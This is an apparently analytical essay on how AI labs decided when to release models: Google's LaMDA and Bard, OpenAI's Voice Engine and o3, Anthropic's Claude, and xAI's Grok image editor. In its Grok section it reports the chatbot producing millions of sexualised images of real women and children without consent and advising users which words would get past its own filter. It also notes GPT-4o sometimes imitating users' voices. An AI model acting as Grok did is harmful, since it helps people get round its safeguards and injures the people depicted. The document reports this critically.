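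The two accounts are compatible, since a product that a company neglects is likely to be unready. Pichai's "few months" is harder to accept, because Google had been turning down proposals to release the chatbot since Meena, and he was estimating, three years afterwards, something that never happened. Brin was not recommending speed in general. He told the same audience that he had made the opposite mistake with Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, by trying to sell it before it was polished or cheap enough.

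### Bard and the fall in Alphabet's shares

Within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google told one of its AI teams to prioritize a response, according to an internal memo that Fortune (2023) described. On 6 February 2023, 68 days after the launch, *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) announced a chatbot called Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Bard first ran on a small version of LaMDA that cost less to serve. Google gave it to selected testers and promised wider access within weeks.

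Asked about the James Webb Space Telescope in a promotional video, Bard claimed that the telescope had taken the first pictures of planets outside the solar system. The Conversation pointed out that the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done that. On 8 February, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9%, and the company lost $100 billion in market value, as Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*.

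The $100 billion fall probably reflected the threat to Google's search business more than a mistake about astronomy. Google also held an event in Paris that day, which disappointed investors, and Coulter and Bensinger linked the fall to fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft's shares rose by 3%, even though its preview of Bing also contained factual errors. If that is right, the fall shows that Google's leaders had reason to worry, because errors were more dangerous for Google than for Microsoft, but also that being late was already hurting the company.

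In early March Google told its staff that Bard was not a search product, but conceded that it could not stop people from using it as one, Fortune (2023) reported. Google opened a public waiting list on 21 March, Fortune reported that day, and removed it on 10 May. Google said LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years. According to the Fox Business account, it also said that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. So the model had improved, but Google had also lowered its standard for release.

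### The replacement effect

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why a firm with a profitable product has less to gain from an invention than a newcomer does. A newcomer gains everything the new product earns, but for the established firm, some of those earnings only replace money it was already making from the old product. Economists call this the replacement effect.

In an invented example, a search company makes a profit of 100 a year. It could launch a chatbot that would earn 30, but the chatbot would draw away searches worth 25, and the company expects embarrassing errors to cost it another 10. Launching would leave it with 100 + 30 − 25 − 10 = 95, so it does better to wait. A newcomer with an identical chatbot has no searches to lose and little reputation to damage, so errors would cost it only 1. It would gain 30 − 1 = 29 by launching, so it launches at once.

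Neither the lost searches alone nor the risk of embarrassment alone would have stopped the search company from launching. Launching would leave it with 105 if there were no risk of embarrassment, or 120 if it lost no searches. It waits because the lost searches use up most of the gain from launching and the risk of embarrassment uses up the rest.

Now suppose the newcomer does launch. The search company loses the 25 in searches either way, so waiting leaves it with 75. If the search company launches too, and the two firms share the chatbot profits equally, it ends up with 100 + 15 − 25 − 10 = 80.

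| The search company's choice | Its profit if no rival launches | Its profit if a rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 75 |
| Launch | 95 | 80 |

Launching was worse than waiting by 5 and is now better by 5, although the chatbot's quality and reliability haven't changed. Lost searches are no longer a reason to wait. If the company has to choose before it knows what the newcomer will do, then on these numbers launching is the better choice once it thinks a rival launch is more likely than not. It should expect a rival launch, because the newcomer would still gain 15 − 1 = 14 in a shared market.

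TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* applied similar reasoning to Google in December 2022. It argued that advertisements fit awkwardly into a conversation, so Google had little reason to replace ordinary search until a competitor made waiting risky. It added that ChatGPT would draw the early criticism and make people more sceptical of chatbots. In the example, that would reduce the search company's loss of 10 from errors and strengthen the case for launching. Lemoine told TheWrap that LaMDA would "smoke ChatGPT" and that Google would release it if it ever felt a real threat, which Google later did.

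It is unclear how much the replacement effect influenced Google. Employees and others familiar with the company told Fox Business that executives worried about the search-advertising business as well as Google's reputation, and search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. But Pichai and Brin both blamed the quality of the chatbot's answers, and Google had been demonstrating AI-written search results internally since early 2022. The timing of Bard is consistent with either motive, because ChatGPT gave Google good reason to move whether it was protecting its advertising or its reputation.

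### OpenAI's case for releasing early

OpenAI explained its reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published three months after ChatGPT's launch. It argued that a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than people) would be safer than a sudden one. If people use a series of steadily stronger models, they can find out what the models do well and badly, and governments have time to write rules while the stakes are fairly low. The developer also learns from how people use the models. OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so a lab that plans without real users is largely guessing.

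OpenAI acknowledged in a later post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, that the case depends on how AI progresses. If AI were to leap from solving toy problems to changing the world, experience with weak models would teach a lab little about the strong one, so it should treat every model with outsized caution. OpenAI says it was thinking this way when it withheld GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the current model is the best available guide to making the next one safe. The Decoder remarked that this second view also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but not to reject it.

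ChatGPT's release provides some support for OpenAI's gradual approach. Pichai's comment about the window suggests that public expectations changed within weeks, as millions of people learned by using ChatGPT that a fluent answer can be false, something no research paper had taught so many people. But a gradual approach requires some control over the size of each step, and OpenAI's staff had underestimated ChatGPT's first-week use by a factor of at least ten.

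Critics of early release say it starts races, because when one lab launches a product, its rivals hurry to respond and cut their checks short. OpenAI conceded that releases might one day risk "accelerating an unsafe race", and said it would then change its plans significantly. Google's behaviour in 2023 suggests that a race, safe or not, had already begun. The Information reported that year that legal reviews of new Bard features could start and finish in a day, and that features which might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. The pace startled some staff and energised others.

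Faster paperwork is not necessarily dangerous, and some of Google's old reviews may have been needlessly slow. The more serious problem for OpenAI's argument is that it assumes releases don't affect the speed of progress. If a release makes every lab build its next model sooner, society starts adapting earlier but has less time to adapt to each advance.

The effect of ChatGPT's release therefore depends on what Google would have done without it. If Pichai is right that Google would have launched a chatbot a few months later, the release brought the competition forward only slightly and gave the public useful experience. If Google would have kept LaMDA to itself for years, as its record since 2020 suggests it might have, ChatGPT brought the competition forward considerably. Bard did not advance the technology, because LaMDA already existed. ChatGPT had a bigger effect on what Google did next,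 which was to merge its two main AI groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, and begin work on the Gemini models. OpenAI also waited at times, holding GPT-4 for about six months before launching it in March 2023.

### Why Anthropic held Claude back

A lab that takes the danger of a race seriously might delay releasing a model, as Anthropic did. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It explained this decision in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March, and released Claude that month, at first to customers who applied for access.

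The post warned that competition could lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy AI systems. Anthropic did not want to speed up progress, so it generally did not publish research on making models more capable. It was also careful about demonstrating its strongest models. A demonstration can spur competitors by showing them what is possible, even if it reveals no methods. Anthropic began to deploy Claude once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. By then ChatGPT was available as a substitute, so releasing Claude would advance the field less than it would have in 2022.

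This explains why Anthropic waited and why it stopped waiting. But if every company except the least cautious one waits until its model is no longer far ahead of what the public can use, that one company decides when they all launch. Anthropic's restraint could therefore delay a race only until another company started it.

The post also gives little attention to money. The researcher Andy Matuschak objected in his notes on it that it never discusses the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, who would all face enormous pressure to go faster. Nor does it explain how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. Commercial motives would fit the release date just as well, since ChatGPT had also proved that there was demand for chatbots. They explain the earlier wait less easily, because Anthropic was a young company without an old product to protect, the kind of firm that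 should launch at once according to the replacement effect. Anthropic published its reasons only after the wait was over, but they are more believable because it gave up a chance to be first.

| Chatbot | Lab | Start of the wait | Public release | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | Described in a paper, January 2020 | None under that name | Not measurable |
| LaMDA | Google | Shown on stage, 18 May 2021 | 10 May 2023, as Bard | 722 days |
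| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Announced, 30 November 2022 | 30 November 2022 | None |
| Claude | Anthropic | Trained, spring 2022 | March 2023, by application | 9 to 12 months |

Claude's figure is closer to a holding time than a release lag, because Anthropic kept the model private while its staff worked with it. Google's 722 days count the wait until anyone could use a Google chatbot. By then, in May 2023, Bard ran on a newer model, PaLM 2, so the public never had open access to the full LaMDA that Pichai had shown on stage.

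### How Google has released models since

Google's leaders began to talk about speed. At its annual conference in 2025, the company presented AI features across its applications, and Pichai said that "decades of research are now becoming reality". Fortune judged that OpenAI might still be ahead in developing models but could not match Google's reach among consumers. An established business can slow a launch, as it did with LaMDA, but it also gives a company billions of people to launch to once it decides to go ahead. Pichai had shown LaMDA on stage in 2021 without a release date. In October 2025 he promised Gemini 3 before the end of the year, and Google released it in November.

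Google now releases models faster, but its launches can still be late. By July 2026 its most powerful model in development, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind schedule, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Half a dozen current and former employees of Google DeepMind, the merged AI group, told Axios that poor morale was contributing to the delays. Some blamed the poor morale on a deal with the Pentagon, and others on feeling one step behind competitors. Google denied that morale was holding back its models, and pointed to strong demand and to the smaller, cheaper Flash models it had released that week.

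Google had kept LaMDA from the public when it already worked well enough to demonstrate. With Gemini 3.5 Pro, employees described trouble developing the model. Search may still have played a part. One DeepMind employee who had worked on training models told Axios anonymously that Google neglected agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely by itself, because it was racing to defend search from ChatGPT. If this one person's explanation is correct, Google's search business was no longer keeping finished models from the public, but it still influenced which models the company built.

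Google had also lost Shazeer for a second time. He had left over the unreleased chatbot, then returned and helped lead the work on Gemini, but by July 2026 he was at OpenAI.

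## Tools that imitate real people: OpenAI's voice cloner and xAI's image editor

A tool that copies a real person's voice or body can hurt someone who has never used it, whereas a chatbot that makes up a fact mostly misleads its user. OpenAI developed a voice cloner called Voice Engine in late 2022 and has never opened it to the public. In 2025, by contrast, Elon Musk's company xAI gave users of X, his social network, an image editor with few limits, and people used it to publicly post fake images of strangers undressed.

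### Voice Engine

Voice Engine needs only a 15-second recording of a person's voice to read any text aloud in that voice. TechCrunch reported that it combines a transformer with a diffusion process and needs no retraining for each new speaker, because it takes the recording as an input along with the text. Anyone who has posted a video of themselves talking has probably published a long enough sample.

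OpenAI used the model well before announcing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, the company began showing it to senior policymakers in summer 2023. That September it used Voice Engine to power ChatGPT's Voice Mode, which used only voices OpenAI had created with hired actors. In November it gave developers a set of preset voices. OpenAI announced the model publicly on 29 March 2024, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* records, more than a year after work began.

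OpenAI seems to have become more cautious at the last moment. According to a draft announcement that TechCrunch described in March 2025, the company planned to launch the cloner on 7 March 2024, with prices, for up to 100 trusted developers. Instead, it unveiled the cloner three weeks after that date with no way to sign up, and only about ten partners had access. One was Lifespan, a hospital group in Rhode Island, whose doctors recreated the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from a video she had made for a school project.

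OpenAI said it limited the release because of the risk of impersonation, and noted that 2024 was an election year. Partners had to get explicit consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and OpenAI watermarked the audio. For wider release, it wanted a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go" list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It also urged banks to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, a change no AI lab could make alone. Jeff Harris, who worked on the product, told TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted to "understand the landscape of where this tech is dangerous", but gave no release date.

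BGR pointed out that Voice Engine was still unreleased more than a year later. OpenAI has since begun a limited release of voice cloning under the name Custom Voices, which it had used in the 2024 draft. According to its developer pages, only "eligible customers" can use the service. They must apply through OpenAI's sales staff, and the speaker must record a statement of consent. OpenAI has therefore put one of its two main safeguards into practice, but ordinary users still cannot clone a voice more than 32 months after the announcement.

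Voice assistants and voice cloners can use closely related technology. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* describes voice models that hold conversations, translate and carry out tasks. In 2024, OpenAI found in testing that GPT-4o, the model behind a newer Voice Mode, occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. The company released it anyway, with a filter that cuts off speech that doesn't match the preset voices.

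### Other voice cloners, withheld and released

Meta and Microsoft also withheld voice cloners. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, which could copy a voice from two seconds of audio. In Meta's tests, transcription software got 1.9% of the words in Voicebox's speech wrong, against 5.9% for VALL-E, an earlier Microsoft model. Meta published the method but withheld the model and code because of the risk of misuse. A year later Microsoft's researchers reported that listeners rated speech from VALL-E 2 as highly as real recordings on two standard test sets. The researchers called VALL-E 2 purely a research project and said they had no plans to put it in a product.

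By then anyone could buy a voice clone. ElevenLabs, a start-up, opened its service in January 2023, and within days users of the message board 4chan were posting fake recordings of celebrities making racist remarks. In response, the company restricted cloning to paying customers, whom it could trace more easily. Coqui, another start-up, published the weights of its XTTS-v2 model in November 2023, and Resemble AI did the same with Chatterbox in 2025.

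| Voice cloner | Maker | First shown | Speech needed | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | ElevenLabs | January 2023 | About a minute | Paying customers |
| Voicebox | Meta | June 2023 | 2 seconds | Meta's researchers |
| XTTS-v2 | Coqui | November 2023 | 6 seconds | Anyone, with open weights |
| Voice Engine | OpenAI | March 2024 | 15 seconds | Chosen partners |
| VALL-E 2 | Microsoft | June 2024 | 3 seconds | Microsoft's researchers |
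| Chatterbox | Resemble AI | May 2025 | A few seconds | Anyone, with open weights |

Few sellers checked for consent as strictly as OpenAI proposed to. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, tested six commercial voice-cloning services. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only required customers to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. The testers easily made clones from publicly available recordings. Descript and Resemble AI had additional checks.

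Cloned voices are convincing enough for fraud. When Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people a real voice and its clone, listeners thought both were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single voice was real or artificial, they recognised clones only about 60% of the time. A scammer has better odds of fooling someone than in these tests, because a frightened parent on a bad phone line isn't expecting a fake.

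It is much harder to say how common such fraud is. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but that figure does not separate out cases that used a cloned voice. In the best-known case, in January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording said it took him less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. The Federal Communications Commission made AI voices in robocalls illegal the next month, shortly before OpenAI dropped its plan for 100 developers. OpenAI has not said whether the two were connected.

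A commentary in GZERO Media made the fair point that OpenAI didn't need a trial with selected users to understand the risks, since criminals were already calling parents in their children's voices. But a trial can also show whether a safeguard works, which OpenAI could not learn from other companies' failures.

### Grok's image editor

xAI sold its chatbot, Grok, as less restricted than its rivals. In August 2025 it added a "Spicy" mode for sexual images and video, and a reporter at The Verge soon got a topless video of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. xAI therefore had a public warning about real people four months before the larger scandal.

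In late December users of X began asking Grok's public account to edit photographs of women and children to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or change their poses. Grok posted the results, often beneath the victim's own picture. Requests rose sharply on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

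Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues, reporters at The New York Times, ran 525,000 of them through one AI model to identify women and another to identify sexual images, then checked a selection by eye. Their deliberately low estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk has sued, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH used AI to help class 12,995 of these as sexualised, then scaled this up to about three million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at roughly 190 a minute.

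The two results differ mainly because CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Its estimate of 23,000 images of children is based on 101 pictures in its sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging someone's age from a picture adds more error. Neither method could determine who had consented, so some of the millions of images may be jokes people made about themselves. But both counts leave out everything people made privately in Grok's app and on its website. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation reported that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

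### What xAI changed, and how governments responded

On 8 January, X first limited image requests on the platform to paying users, which cut the numbers considerably but left the harmful feature available to anyone who paid. On 14 January, X stopped Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing, for all users. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that xAI also promised to block such images elsewhere in Grok, but only in places where they were illegal.

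The changes worked better on X than outside it. In February, Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and told it that the people shown did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or similar requests. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still on Grok's platform.

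Governments reacted within days (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, which was probably the most effective response, since xAI had to negotiate to get the blocks lifted. Formal investigations have been much slower. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened one into X on 12 January, and it was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content (Ofcom, 2026, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*). Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. But British online safety law covers many chatbots only partly, and Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app.

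The European Commission opened its own case in January. The case was still unresolved on 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examined X's compliance with that law. The Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X had filed three of these assessments without covering Grok, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". The European Union's new ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the week of 3 December. Vergnolle doubts that more rules will help if the Commission doesn't enforce the ones it has.

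American states turned to consumer protection law. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued xAI, which Musk's rocket company SpaceX had bought in February. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026) reports that Virginia's investigators found Grok advising users which words to avoid to get past its own filter. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported a third state suit on 1 December. More than a dozen individuals have also sued. In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato wants a court to order permanent safeguards, as Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reports. xAI argues in its defence that an obviously fictitious image cannot breach anyone's privacy.

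No court has yet settled who is responsible. X says its users broke its terms and worked hard to get round its safeguards, and SpaceX is suing at least two people for allegedly doing so. American law generally protects a platform from liability for what its users post, but that protection is much less certain here because xAI's own model made the pictures and its own account published them.

### Whether substitutes made either choice harmless

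The best defence of xAI's release starts with the fact that xAI did not invent this abuse. Apps that undress women in photographs have existed since 2019, and people have been able to make such images on their own computers since Stable Diffusion's release. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* found that non-consensual AI images on the platform went well beyond Grok. WIRED reported in December 2025 that people were also getting Gemini and ChatGPT to put women in bikinis. A hosted tool at least leaves records for the police, and xAI could restrict it within two weeks, which nobody can do with open weights. In addition, most uses of an image editor are harmless.

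The numbers weaken this defence. TechSpot reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh found Grok's account posting about 6,700 sexualised or undressed images an hour in early January, while the five leading websites for such material averaged 79. Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake pornography, which held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Neither comparison is exact, because videos take more work than pictures and the websites' public posts leave out what people make in private. But the gap is so large that most of Grok's images probably wouldn't have been made otherwise. People who would never have looked for an undressing app could get an image by typing one sentence under a photograph, and the victim and her acquaintances would see the result.

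xAI could have released its image editor with better safeguards. Its rivals' filters sometimes failed, but they blocked the requests that Reuters tried. xAI's staffing and policy choices explain the missing safeguards better than technical difficulty does. The Washington Post reported that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and that xAI had loosened its rules on sexual content to make the chatbot more popular.

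Grok's history also strengthens OpenAI's case for withholding Voice Engine. Withholding it probably did little to stop organised criminals, who could pay ElevenLabs or download XTTS-v2. But Grok made a large difference to misuse by everyone else, even though undressing apps already existed. A free voice cloner inside ChatGPT would have been available to hundreds of millions of people, including schoolchildren with a grudge and estranged husbands. A fake call is also harder to deal with afterwards than a fake post, because the person who answers it has to decide at once whether to send money, and often no recording survives to check for a watermark.

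This is a better argument for keeping a cloner out of a free consumer app than for almost three years of near-total restriction. In December 2023 Meta released a public demo of a voice cloner called Audiobox, which made people read aloud a sentence that changed every 50 seconds so that they could not use someone else's recording. OpenAI had proposed a similar check and could have tried it much earlier with paying customers. However, the delay did little harm to people who had lost their voices, because they could use the same substitutes as fraudsters.

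### What the two choices were worth

xAI got attention. On 6 January X's head of product said that the previous four days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, Le Monde reported in March.

There is less evidence that the attention turned into money. Fortune (2026) put Grok's users at 117 million in June, of whom 1.6% paid, compared with roughly 5% of ChatGPT's in 2025. xAI lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, according to Social Media Today.

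The legal bill may be large. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (WIRED, May 2026) reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images. *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (MLex, 2026) gives a lower figure from August. SpaceX did not say how much of either sum was for Grok. If a tenth of the $530 million was for Grok, xAI would need 100,000 extra subscribers paying $30 a month for about a year and a half to cover it. SpaceX also told investors that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into such images. *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (The Star, 2026) notes that this had already happened.

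OpenAI gave up a business that ElevenLabs then built. By the end of 2025 ElevenLabs had annualised revenue of about $330 million, and a few weeks later investors valued it at $11 billion. But much of that revenue came from products other than cloning, and OpenAI's own annualised revenue had by then passed $20 billion, so its caution lost it relatively little revenue. OpenAI could also keep selling its preset voices, which are all most customers need from a talking assistant. Even those carried some legal risk. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a voice called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had declined to work with the company, complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI said it had hired a different actress and never meant to imitate Johansson.

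## Models too costly to offer as shown: Sora, o3 and the mathematics models of 2025

In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Google showed several models that would have been very expensive to offer widely in the form people first saw. The first public versions were usually weaker and cheaper to run, though they often had the same name. By contrast, cost did not keep Voice Engine from the public, since OpenAI was already using it for ChatGPT's voices.

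### How serving cost adds up

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the lab's chips have to run a calculation through the model's parameters. Larger models therefore tend to cost more per token. A reasoning model also writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and the lab pays for those tokens too, including the ones users never see. To get better results, the lab can have the model attempt the same problem many times and choose an answer by vote. The cost of one task is roughly:

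cost per task = number of attempts × tokens per attempt × cost per token

*We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests AI models on abstract puzzles, found the same trade-off at every major lab. Labs can raise accuracy to some extent by paying for longer reasoning and more attempts, but efficiency falls steeply.

The lab's total cost is then the cost per task times the number of tasks its users bring, and it needs enough chips to run them all. Most models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have been scarce for years. Fortune (2023) described a blog post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly said the shortage was delaying the company's plans.

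A chip being used to serve customers can't train the next model at the same time. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* reports that researchers at OpenAI have to apply to executives for computing credits, and that those who didn't work on language models often got too few or none. A lab may therefore hold back even a profitable model if the same chips would earn more elsewhere or speed up its research.

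### o3

OpenAI showed its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, with results from ARC Prize's test, ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives a few examples of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

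Each attempt used about 56,000 tokens at either setting, so almost all the extra cost came from more attempts. At $80 per million tokens, six attempts cost about $27 a puzzle and 1,024 attempts cost $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. The higher setting solved 12 more of the 100 puzzles and cost an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle solved.

None of these figures is what OpenAI paid. ARC Prize had to base its estimates on the price of another OpenAI model, and it changed which model it used twice, although the computing used in the test stayed the same. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reports that in December 2024 ARC Prize put the lower setting at $6,677 for a larger set of 400 puzzles, or about $17 each. *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the estimate for the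 higher setting had risen from about $3,000 a puzzle to about $30,000. In December 2025, ARC Prize adopted the $80 price of o3-pro, a later model.

A rough estimate is enough to show why a lab could not have sold the preview to everyone. Suppose a lab has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month and ask ten questions as demanding as an ARC puzzle. Each month, the lab takes in $20 million and has to answer 10 million hard questions. The table uses ARC Prize's costs, including those for models that OpenAI later released.

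| Version | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | Cost per month for a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 | $45.6 billion |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $27 | $270 million |
| o3-pro, high setting | 59.3% | $4.16 | $41.6 million |
| o3 as released, high setting | 60.8% | $0.50 | $5 million |
| o4-mini, high setting | 58.7% | $0.41 | $4.1 million |

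With six attempts per question, the preview would cost more than 13 times what the subscribers pay. List prices include the lab's profit, so its real costs would be lower. Even at a quarter of the list price, though, the lab would spend $67.5 million to earn $20 million. With the released o3, it would have $15 million left for everything else.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days after showing it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that o3 scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting the model often timed out and returned only 37 of 100 answers, so ARC Prize did not count that result. The 60.8% in the table comes from a later test.

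OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview it had demonstrated. It also confirmed that the released model could take images as input, and that users could not get the preview's level of computing per task. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat. It had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI test's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model directly on them.

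Because all this changed at once, the drop from 75.7% to 60.8% does not isolate the effect of using less computing. Cost may explain the four-month wait, but that is an inference, since OpenAI would have needed time to train and test a different model anyway.

The public waited 117 days for a model called o3, but longer for the ability shown in the preview. ARC Prize later introduced a harder test, ARC-AGI-2, and early data suggested that the preview might score under 30% on it even at the expensive setting. On 4 December 2025, Google gave subscribers to its most expensive plan a reasoning mode that scored 45.1% on the test with the help of code (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*). If ARC Prize's forecast was right, people who could afford that plan had something better than the o3 preview on the test within 349 days of the preview's demonstration.

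### The Mathematical Olympiad models

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for high-school students, with six problems worth 42 points in total. On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems and earned 35 points, enough for a gold medal. The model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without the internet or other tools. Two days later Google announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

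OpenAI announced its result before 28 July, although the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until then, according to Edwards (2025) in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. But Wei wrote, in a thread that Willison copied, that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability "for several months". Altman said "many months", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI’s Experimental AI Matches Gold Medal Math Olympiad Performance, GPT-5 Launch Soon*.

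Both men explained that the model was experimental, and Altman added that it used new research techniques. Neither gave cost as the reason for the wait, but a post by an OpenAI researcher, reproduced in Willison (2025), suggests that it mattered. The researcher wrote that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had thought for seconds and that this one "thinks for hours". The researcher added that people at leading labs usually know what is possible months before anyone else, but that this result was brand new and had surprised many colleagues. OpenAI was therefore probably not holding back a finished product, and some of the wait was ordinary development.

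Within 11 days, on 1 August, Google gave subscribers a variation of its gold-medal model. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) describes this version as faster and more usable from day to day, whereas the original took hours over hard problems. In Google's own tests, the faster version reached only bronze-medal level on the same Olympiad. Subscribers got a fixed number of prompts a day on a plan that, according to VentureBeat, cost $249.99 a month. Google gave the full model to a small group of mathematicians and academics.

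Bronze was still a real improvement, since the public models that researchers tried on the problems that July scored at most 13 points, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal, Gizmodo reported. The research group Epoch AI was less impressed by the labs' results, because it thought that models already on sale had many of the underlying abilities needed to solve such problems. In one outside test, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of the Olympiad problems when given four tries. If Epoch AI is right, the labs' July results came partly from applying a modest improvement and a lot of computing to abilities that public models already had.

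Subscribers to the same Google plan got gold-medal performance in February 2026, when Google upgraded the mode. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports this result on the 2025 problems, which had been public for almost seven months, so it is a slightly easier achievement than the original. The wait for this ability was about 20 times as long as the 11 days Google took to release a product.

The cost then fell a long way. In 2025, Google had offered its gold-medal-standard model only to a few mathematicians. A year later Cline, a company that makes a coding tool, ran eight models on the 2026 Olympiad and had the proofs graded blind. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with open weights, scored 30 points for 12 cents, about 1/140 of what Claude Fable 5 cost. The gold-medal cutoff was 29, so a slightly worse run would have missed it, but even the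 several runs that might be needed to be sure of a gold medal would cost very little.

### Sora

Generating video takes far more computing than generating a single picture. OpenAI previewed Sora, which makes video from written descriptions, on 15 February 2024 and released it on 9 December, 298 days later. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal in March that Sora was still "much, much more expensive" than the image generator DALL-E. She said OpenAI had concentrated on making the most capable model it could and would now work on making it cheap and easy to use. She was also cautious because convincing fake videos might affect that year's elections, as Hetzner (2024) reports in *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*.

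By October people were asking OpenAI whether computing or safety was delaying Sora. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, answered that the company needed to perfect the model, get "safety/impersonation/other things right", and scale up computing (Drecksler, *Highlights from OpenAI's Ask Me Anything on Reddit*). In the same Reddit session, Altman mentioned "hard decisions" about how to divide computing among many good ideas (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CEO*).

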